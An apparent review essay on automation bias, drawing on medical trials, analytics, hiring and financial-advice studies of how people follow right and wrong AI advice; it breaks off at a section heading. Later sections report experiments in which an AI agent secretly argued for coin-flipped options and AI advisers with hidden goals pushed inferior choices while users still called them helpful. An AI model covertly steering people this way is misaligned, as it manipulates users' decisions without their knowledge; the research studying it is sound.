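The calculations so far assume that the caseworker and the LLM err independently, but an incomplete or unusual file may mislead both. Suppose the LLM again errs in 100 cases, but the caseworker is also wrong in 60 of them instead of 20. The caseworker now receives wrong advice on only 40 correct judgments and changes 12 of them. But the LLM is right in only 140 of the cases that the caseworker gets wrong, so its advice corrects 84 mistakes, down from 108. Accuracy is 87.2 percent, compared with 88.4 percent when errors were independent.

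If the caseworker is wrong in all 100 cases that the LLM gets wrong, there are no negative consultations. Accuracy still falls further, to 86 percent, and in those 100 cases the LLM confirms the caseworker's wrong decision. A study that counted only negative consultations would find the LLM harmless.

Berger and colleagues' figures suggest that people's errors and the AI's partly coincide. Across their ten datasets, the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. It correctly disagreed with the person in 21 percent of all cases and wrongly disagreed in 13 percent. Because each decision had two options, this means people were right in about 73 percent of the cases that the AI got right, but only about 57 percent of those it got wrong.

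### Results pooled across experiments

The ten datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting fake videos, judging whether news headlines were true, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Berger and colleagues mainly wanted to test a way of combining independent human and AI judgments, but they also calculated how often people accepted advice that contradicted their own view. People did so in 34 percent of cases when the advice was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong.

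By this measure, people erred more often by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. The 20 percent is far below the roughly 80 percent of wrong chatbot answers that people followed in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, partly because Berger and colleagues tried to exclude people who would have given the same wrong answer without advice.

The two acceptance rates can be separated into an ability and a tendency. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people tell a signal from noise:

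discrimination = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

reluctance = −½ × [z(acceptance of right advice) + z(acceptance of wrong advice)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50 percent at zero. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a discrimination of zero. Someone who tends to reject advice has a positive reluctance. The pooled rates of 34 and 20 percent give a discrimination of about 0.4 and a reluctance of about 0.6, so people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and tended to keep their own answer.

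The remedy depends on whether people accept too little advice or fail to recognise when the AI is wrong. In one dataset, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so accepting more advice would have helped. In another, people classified book reviews as positive or negative with 88 percent accuracy, compared with the AI's 84 percent. They needed to get better at recognising the AI's errors, because accepting more advice indiscriminately would not have helped.

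The 34 and 20 percent figures probably overstate the AI's influence. Combined with the rates of disagreement, they imply that right advice raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 11. But Berger and colleagues' direct comparisons of accuracy imply a rise of only about 5.5 points and a fall of about 5.3. Differences in averaging may explain some of this gap. More of it may be due to people changing their answers simply because they looked again, since in some of the medical datasets they judged the same cases twice, in one experiment at least two weeks apart. The lower figures imply that advice improved overall accuracy by about 3 points.

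Whether that counts as success depends on the comparison. Berger and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to support the view that AI advice tends to improve people's decisions. A harder test is whether people with AI do better than either people or AI alone. Berger and colleagues write that it is still largely unknown when this happens. The caseworker with the better LLM passes only the easier test, because 88.4 percent is higher than the caseworker's 80 percent alone but lower than the LLM's 90 percent.

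Most of these results also come from systems that output a label or a probability. Only one of the ten datasets involved an LLM, the older ChatGPT 3.5, which checked headlines. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that agreement and switch rates are poorly suited to conversations with an LLM, since its influence may build up over many turns with no single moment of decision. A user might also accept an LLM's argument but reject its recommendation, and a switch rate would record this as no reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether users open the LLM's sources and whether they achieve their goals.

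### When deference raises accuracy

A high rate of over-reliance does not necessarily mean that people should defer less. In a study Microsoft published in October 2026, MAI-DxO, an AI system for medical diagnosis, was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from a medical journal, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026).

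Suppose such a physician diagnoses 1,000 of these cases and then sees the AI's answer to each. The table compares three ways of treating advice that contradicts the physician's diagnosis, with errors assumed to be independent.

| Response to contrary advice | Decisions made worse | Decisions made better | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reject it | 0 | 0 | 36% |
| Accept 34% of right and 20% of wrong advice, as in the pooled results | 12 | 181 | 53% |
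| Always accept it | 61 | 531 | 83% |

The physician who always defers has the highest accuracy of the three, despite an over-reliance rate of 100 percent, the worst possible. A physician who could recognise all of the AI's errors would be more accurate still, at about 89 percent. A physician with no specific reason to doubt the AI's answer would usually do worse by overruling it, because when exactly one of the two is right, it is the AI about nine times in ten.

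This calculation applies to the study's conditions, which were unlike a hospital's. In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system under test starts with a short summary and asks for further information or orders tests. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case report, and invents a realistic result if the report has none. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. The study also compared the AI with physicians, and did not test physicians who had the AI's advice.

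The choice of physicians also matters. A Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays the criticism that hospitals normally give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. If a specialist were right in 90 percent of such cases, always deferring to the AI would lower accuracy to 83 percent.

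## Evidence from medicine

Long before LLMs existed, clinicians used programs that suggested diagnoses, read electrocardiograms or marked suspicious spots on scans. The best-known figures on automation bias come from studies of those programs. Newer studies test LLMs, but mostly on written cases and simulated patients.

### The record before LLMs

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a medication error in which a pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the ordering system when the patient needed Dilantin, a seizure drug. A nurse then noticed that the screen on the drug cabinet did not match the handwritten entry in the patient's record, but trusted the screen.

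According to PSQH, a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that clinicians dropped their own correct decisions for wrong computer advice 6 to 11 percent of the time. The 7 percent rate of these "negative consultations" in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment falls within that range. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* gives the 6 percent, from a study of a diagnostic program, as a share of cases. If those cases include ones in which the program was right, clinicians who received wrong advice must have switched to it more than 6 percent of the time.

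PSQH also credits Goddard and colleagues with finding that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. This increase is relative, so if clinicians alone err in 20 of 100 cases, wrong advice would bring the number to about 25. The effect probably varies with the task, since Liu, Han and colleagues note in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Lyell and Coiera reviewed research on that connection in 2017.

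Few of the older studies tracked whether errors affected treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites one that did, a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots.

The most dramatic figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the researchers had prepared themselves but presented as the work of a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

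| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, because the radiologists never read the images without advice. Correct suggestions may account for some of the 80 percent. Sánchez adds that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for anyone. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often radiologists are led astray in a clinic, though it is good evidence that even very experienced ones can be.

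In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Of the scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable without the AI but only 23 percent with it. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 60 to 47 percent, while very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. Each group had only three readers, so the result for very experienced readers may not hold for other experts.

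Those were commission errors, but Sánchez also describes an experiment on omission errors, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it, apparently because the absence of a mark reassured them.

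In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so it is not clear that doctors defer to machines in particular.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

The most direct test of wrong advice from an LLM is a randomised trial in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case was optional, and they could also use their usual reference sources.

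Half the doctors had access to ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The confidence intervals below come from the preprint.

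| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

"Diagnostic accuracy" here is a score for the whole answer. Doctors earned a point for each plausible diagnosis, each correct finding for or against it, and each good next step. The diagnosis they considered most likely was worth up to 18 points. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), had set it at only two. The heavier weight ties the first row of the table closely to the second, so the two rows are less independent than they appear. The weight does not affect the second row.

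In each group, 22 doctors each diagnosed six cases, giving 132 answers. Their top-choice diagnosis was correct in about 119 answers when the advice was unmodified and about 100 when it contained planted errors.

The effect of each wrong suggestion was probably much larger than these averages. Both groups saw the same advice on three of the cases. If they did equally well on those, all 19 lost diagnoses came from the 66 answers for which the advice was wrong, a loss of 29 percentage points instead of 14. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If doctors read the advice for 70 percent of those 66 answers, or 46, and the errors affected no other answers, the loss was about 41 points when doctors read wrong advice.

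That last figure is a rough estimate. A doctor who noticed a planted error might then have distrusted sound advice, so some of the 19 losses may belong to the other three cases. Doctors may also have used ChatGPT mainly when a case puzzled them.

Like the mammogram experiment, the trial had no group without advice, so it cannot separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of sound advice. Suppose doctors working alone would have diagnosed 80 percent of the three altered cases correctly, compared with 90 percent with sound advice and 61 percent with wrong advice. The trial would show the same 29-point gap, but wrong advice would account for only 19 of those points. The other ten would come from the benefit of sound advice. The doctors also did not record a first judgment, so nobody can count the negative consultations.

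When clinicians see an AI's suggestion may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to the suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. The doctors in Pakistan could open ChatGPT's recommendation first.

The doctors in the trial were still vulnerable to automation bias after 20 hours of AI training. As Sánchez points out, every participant had been trained, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, although people sometimes cite it as proof that AI training does not work. The researchers returned to the problem in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

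### Errors the AI made by itself

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those an LLM makes on its own. Several recent studies instead left the AI's own mistakes in place.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a system that listens to a consultation and updates a list of likely diagnoses as doctor and patient talk. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomly switched the copilot's display on or off for each. When the display was off, the copilot still ran and the researchers recorded its suggestions.

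This supplies the comparison missing from the trial in Pakistan. When the copilot was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent) where the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40 percent) where the doctor could not. Most of the apparent deference was therefore doctors and AI independently making the same mistake. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so seeing the suggestion could have had no effect or a large one.

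Correct suggestions had an effect of about the same size. Doctors' first diagnosis matched them in 82 percent of consultations when the display was on and 64 percent when it was off. Since the copilot was right more often than wrong, doctors diagnosed more accurately overall. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75 percent of consultations with the copilot and 65 percent without it.

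The comparison somewhat overstates the copilot's benefit, because Cusacovich and colleagues did not let doctors use any other reference source. One of the paper's listed affiliations is Medsys, which makes the copilot. The researchers report that the copilot helped most on the hardest cases and did slight harm on the easiest. However, they defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors got wrong, and a case that a few doctors got wrong by bad luck would tend to look easier the next time, with or without AI.

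How an LLM presents its answer may affect how often doctors accept a wrong one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five with brief reasons, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

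| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Radiologists followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5 of 20 cases | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 7 of 20 cases | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 cases | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists often followed the first entry in a list of alternatives when it was wrong, which is surprising because such a list should make a doctor consider more than one possibility. But the rates come from a handful of cases, which differed between formats, and they include radiologists who would have made the same error unaided.

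Step-by-step reasoning looks like the best format, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it helps doctors catch errors. Some of its advantage came from GPT-4 making fewer mistakes when it had to reason in steps. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They caution that this restriction also removes the cases in which an LLM's help made the most difference.

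Two other recent papers concern AI that is not generative. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2021 on 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers who examined X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first judged each image without AI help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and later its verdict. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback improved participants' accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, and not among students when the patient had an injury or disease. Participants' trust in the AI fell over the session, which was appropriate given how often it was wrong.

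Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a program that underlines behaviours relevant to autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the program was wrong, clinicians still in training were right in 0 percent of cases and fully trained clinicians in 67 percent. However, the 21 clinicians made only 42 decisions with the program, and the published percentages fit only if the trainees were right in none of four cases with a wrong suggestion and the trained clinicians in four of six. With so few cases, the difference is only a hint that experience protects clinicians from the program's errors.

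The hint is consistent with the mammogram and aneurysm experiments. Less experienced doctors also have more to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), LLM-generated lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and the gain was much smaller when the lists were biased. A hospital that gave an LLM only to senior staff would avoid some errors but miss most of the benefit.

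A doctor who changes an answer after seeing an AI's may be correcting an oversight rather than deferring to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had revised their ratings of mammograms after seeing an AI's ratings. They gave two main reasons about equally often: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, or they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. The residents may not have reported their motives accurately, but hospitals buy these systems to point out what doctors overlook, so changes made for the first reason are an intended benefit.

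### A chatbot in a working hospital

The studies so far used test cases, but Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing the specialist, two-thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. It asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and the consultations then averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who had not used PreA.

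Such hurried conditions ought to encourage doctors to adopt whatever the report suggests. To test this, Tao and colleagues trained a program on 876 of the doctors' clinical notes to distinguish those written after a PreA report from the rest. The program did no better than chance. The two groups of notes also did not differ significantly in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the LLM's content.

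The program's findings are good evidence that doctors did not copy text wholesale, but the researchers had deliberately made copying awkward by having doctors read the report on the patient's phone. If a doctor adopted a diagnosis from the report and wrote it in the usual shorthand, the program would have little to detect.

The trial also did not establish how often PreA was wrong. Its diagnoses agreed with the doctor's in 67 percent of the sampled cases and conflicted in only a few percent. In most of the others, the doctor had not recorded a diagnosis. This level of agreement would be expected if PreA was usually right, but also if doctors usually followed it. If 5 percent of the reports contained a wrong diagnosis and doctors adopted 30 percent of those, the errors would affect about nine of the 576 sampled notes from PreA patients, far too few to make the two sets of notes distinguishable.

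The doctors' opinions seem at odds with the finding of no influence. Of the 111 doctors, 72 rated PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. Perhaps the suggestions mostly confirmed what the doctors already thought. The trial doesn't show whether doctors resisted PreA's errors, because nobody identified the errors.

### Good advice that doctors do not use

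Doctors also fail to benefit from advice that is better than their own judgment. The standard example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), a trial with an older model, GPT-4. According to Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half with conventional references alone and half with GPT-4 as well. The median scores were 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

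Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have seen the right answers and dismissed them, written poor prompts, or anchored on a first idea, but the trial did not test any of these explanations. A doctor who types a vague question may never receive the answer that scored 92 percent. The copilot study is more informative about whether doctors dismiss right answers, because the suggestions appeared on the screen unasked. Doctors there still put something else first in 16 of the 89 consultations in which the copilot was right.

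The results of the two trials with ChatGPT and GPT-4 are compatible. One compared good advice with bad, and the other compared access to good advice with no access. A doctor who cannot easily tell good advice from bad will sometimes accept bad advice and reject good advice. Sánchez proposes that these mistakes are more likely in open-ended diagnosis than in screening, where a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it. Checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is plausible, but no trial has tested it directly.

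### The studies compared

| Study | Who took part | AI | Share of wrong advice | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Simulated | 12 of 40 images | 20–46% correct with wrong advice, 80–82% with right advice |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | 9 readers | Real image detector | 10 of 20 scans | Inexperienced readers cleared 23% of falsely marked scans, 63% without AI |
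| Qazi's trial | 44 trained doctors | ChatGPT-4o with planted errors | 3 of 6 cases | Top diagnosis 76% against 91% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors | Real LLM system | 51 of 140 consultations | 57% matched wrong advice, 40% when it was hidden (not significant) |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Real LLM | 4 to 7 of 20 cases | 25–80% followed wrong advice, depending on format |
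| Rainey and colleagues | 94 students and radiographers | Real image classifier | 9 of 21 examinations | Accuracy improved, but not when the AI was wrong |
| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians | Real text classifier | 10 of 42 decisions | 57% correct with AI, 67% without (not significant) |
| Tao and colleagues | 111 specialists, 2,069 patients | Real LLM | Unknown | No detectable difference in notes |
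| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians | Real LLM | Not planted | Score 76% with AI, 74% without |

The percentages in the last column should not be averaged, since some count correct answers, some count matches with the AI, and the comparison groups differ. The fourth column shows that at least a fifth of the advice was wrong in every study that measured this. Doctors may respond differently to a system that rarely errs, partly because its few errors may come in more unusual cases.

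### Outcomes for patients

None of the LLM studies in the table measured whether patients recovered, deteriorated or died. The trial in China recorded time, satisfaction and notes. The others used written cases, stored images or simulated patients, so a wrong diagnosis had no consequences. In practice, a test result or a colleague may correct a wrong first diagnosis the next day, before it does any harm, or the error may delay treatment by months.

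The best evidence on outcomes comes from breast screening with image detectors. In the Swedish MASAI trial, whose results Sánchez summarises, nearly 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by standard double reading. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. If readers had been overlooking cancers that the AI failed to mark, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, so the trial gave no sign of this. The researchers did not measure deaths or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused trouble.

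In the laboratory, the NHS readers missed many more of the cancers that the AI had missed, but the images were chosen to include many such cases. In ordinary screening, as studied in MASAI, the AI's help with other cancers evidently outweighed any such effect. This result does not carry over to LLMs that suggest diagnoses, which do a different job and make different mistakes.

A comparable trial of an LLM would have to be very large. Suppose an LLM is wrong in 5 percent of cases, doctors would have been right without it in 80 percent of those, and wrong advice overturns 30 percent of their correct judgments. That makes 12 decisions in 1,000 worse. If one in ten of those decisions seriously harms a patient, wrong advice causes 1.2 serious harms per 1,000 patients. If the rate of serious harm is otherwise ten per 1,000, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients in each group to detect that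 increase reliably. It would also measure only the net effect, which is the harm caused by wrong advice minus the harm prevented by good advice.

Smaller studies could fill part of the gap by following individual errors. A hospital could record each doctor's diagnosis before and after seeing an LLM's advice, use later tests and follow-up to establish the correct diagnosis, and trace what happened to each patient whose doctor had changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. None of the studies described here did this with an LLM.

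Little is known about how using AI affects doctors' skills in the long term. Sánchez found only one direct study, from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. In the three months before its introduction, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

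Legal claims are becoming another source of information. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI use as a possible factor. Claims can show how particular errors reached patients but, like the reports in AI incident databases, cannot show how often such errors occur.

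## Evidence from data analysis, software, law, hiring and government

In medicine, a later test can often show whether a doctor was wrong to follow an AI system. Many other professional decisions cannot be checked this way. For example, two statistical methods may both suit a study, or two applicants may be equally qualified for a job. An AI system can still influence which one people choose, and some of the strongest effects measured so far come from such decisions.

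### Analysts and an agent with an assigned opinion

*Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, worked with an AI agent that secretly favoured one side of each decision. The researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the task concerned a fictional farming cooperative that offers its members an optional, subsidised advisory service. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent.

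Each analyst spent about an hour on the data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions that came up and the options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels of productivity, with adjustments | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
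| Which farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option, but the choice can change the result. Suppose advised farms grow 6 percent more per hectare but also spend more on fertiliser, so yield per dollar rises by only 1 percent. Both calculations are correct, but the service passes the board's test only on yield per hectare.

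For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

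On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. Random choice would have produced agreement half the time, so the 86 percent includes many choices the analysts would have made anyway. A better measure of the agent's influence is how much more often they chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered this comparison and three others.

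| Outcome | Effect of the agent's position (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 | Below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 | Below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the agent's position had no effect. The effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But each analyst made only one recommendation, and a simple comparison of two groups of 25 people has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the trial was too small to reliably distinguish a 17-point effect from no effect.

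The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61 percent for always predicting the more common recommendation. This makes sense because those decisions determine whether the estimate clears the board's threshold. But four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, with only about three analysts for each, so the 82 percent needs to be confirmed with new participants.

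KIberblick reports that in 77 percent of decisions the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and that in 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Hearing the agent's position first resembles anchoring, except that the agent also supplied arguments. The agent also swayed analysts who had already taken a side. They switched 60 percent of the time when it disagreed with them, and the 53-point effect in the table implies that only about 7 percent switched when it agreed.

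### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

An analyst who chose yield per hectare without the agent would probably give some of the same reasons, because there are a limited number of good ones for using that measure. Near-verbatim repetition is harder to explain this way. The analysts' silence about the agent is weaker evidence of self-deception, since people who find an argument convincing do not usually say where they heard it. It does show that a reader could not have detected the agent's influence from the analysts' explanations.

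The trial has several limits. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Late registration leaves more room to choose comparisons that suit the early data, although such choices could hardly produce a 72-point effect. The experiment used a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. IT之家 reports that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how much people followed the agent, but 50 people are too few to rule out such differences.

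Unlike an ordinary agent, the agent was also instructed to take a side, but an agent without those instructions still chose the same five options in 91 percent of test runs. Two teams that each left all five decisions to this second agent would make identical choices at least 83 percent of the time (0.91 × 0.91), compared with about 3 percent if they flipped coins. A city that commissioned two evaluations of its job-training programme could therefore mistake one model's usual choices for independent agreement.

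But the agent made the analysts' work much better in other respects. According to IT之家, 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that banned the agent would probably get more independent analyses, but more of them would be wrong.

### Is it a bias when both options are defensible?

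As Herdagdelen and colleagues note, the usual definition of over-reliance assumes a right answer, and these decisions had no right answer. Each finished report was as defensible as its alternative. One could argue that nothing went wrong, because the analysts had to choose something, the agent gave honest reasons, and it is sensible for a person without a view to adopt a reasonable one after hearing an argument.

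But the answer changes if we judge by what people would conclude on reflection. An analyst would presumably agree that a coin flip should not decide whether a cooperative keeps its advisory service, and here it largely decided the choices that led to that recommendation. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, so the analysts were weighing one side's case. "Bias" seems a fair word for someone who knew of the alternative and did not ask about it, but not for someone who heard the argument, considered the alternative and agreed. We cannot tell from the trial how many analysts belonged to each group, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along.

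The trial also had no human adviser for comparison, so a confident colleague who spoke first might have had the same effect.

This difficulty disappears when one option is clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people rated options for financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had, by design, one best option and three inferior ones, such as a product that did not exist. Advisers with a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight. For example, if 20 percent of people preferred an option at first, multiplying the odds by five would bring the share to 56 percent. The largest shift was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20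 for emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 79 to 87 percent of participants still called these advisers helpful.

### Hiring with a biased assistant

Hiring resembles the analysts' task in that a single choice between two equally qualified applicants cannot be shown to be wrong, although a pattern across many choices can. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen applicants with recommendations from simulated LLMs. The jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, and the résumés came from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025). The researchers varied how strongly the recommendations favoured one race. Participants worked through a total of 1,526 screening scenarios, about three each, according to TechRepublic's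 *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or neutral AI. With biased AI, they chose the applicants it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that people who worked with severely biased AI made decisions slightly less biased than its recommendations.

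The experiment is persuasive because participants chose the groups at equal rates without AI, so the preference came from the recommendations. If they had favoured one group from the start, their agreement with the biased system might only have reflected their own preference, as in selective adherence. No real jobs depended on the participants' choices, and the experiment is less informative about personnel departments, where recruiters see many more applicants, may interview them and have to deal with the results of their decisions.

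How far the result applies also depends on how biased real systems are. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an earlier test by Wilson and Caliskan in which LLMs screening résumés favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of cases. TechRepublic reports that biased outcomes rose by 22.2 percent when the résumés contained only a name and a job title, which would particularly affect applicants with little work history. Newer models may be more or less biased.

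A hiring system that many employers use pushes them all in the same direction, unlike the coin flips in the analysts' trial, which pushed different people in different directions. The system's errors therefore accumulate against the same applicants. New York City requires an independent bias audit before employers use automated tools for hiring decisions. If recruiters copy a tool as closely as these participants did, the city can learn a good deal about the eventual decisions by auditing the tool. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that regulation also needs to address the loss of autonomy among the people who make these decisions.

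Some evidence links closer attention to AI advice with more independence from it. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), a field experiment on screening creative ideas, used mouse movements to track how evaluators engaged with AI recommendations. When evaluators engaged more deeply with recommendations to fail a submission on objective criteria, they overrode the AI more often. Close reading may have led evaluators to find faults in the advice, or evaluators who already disagreed may have read it more closely.

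### Security analysts and suspicious emails

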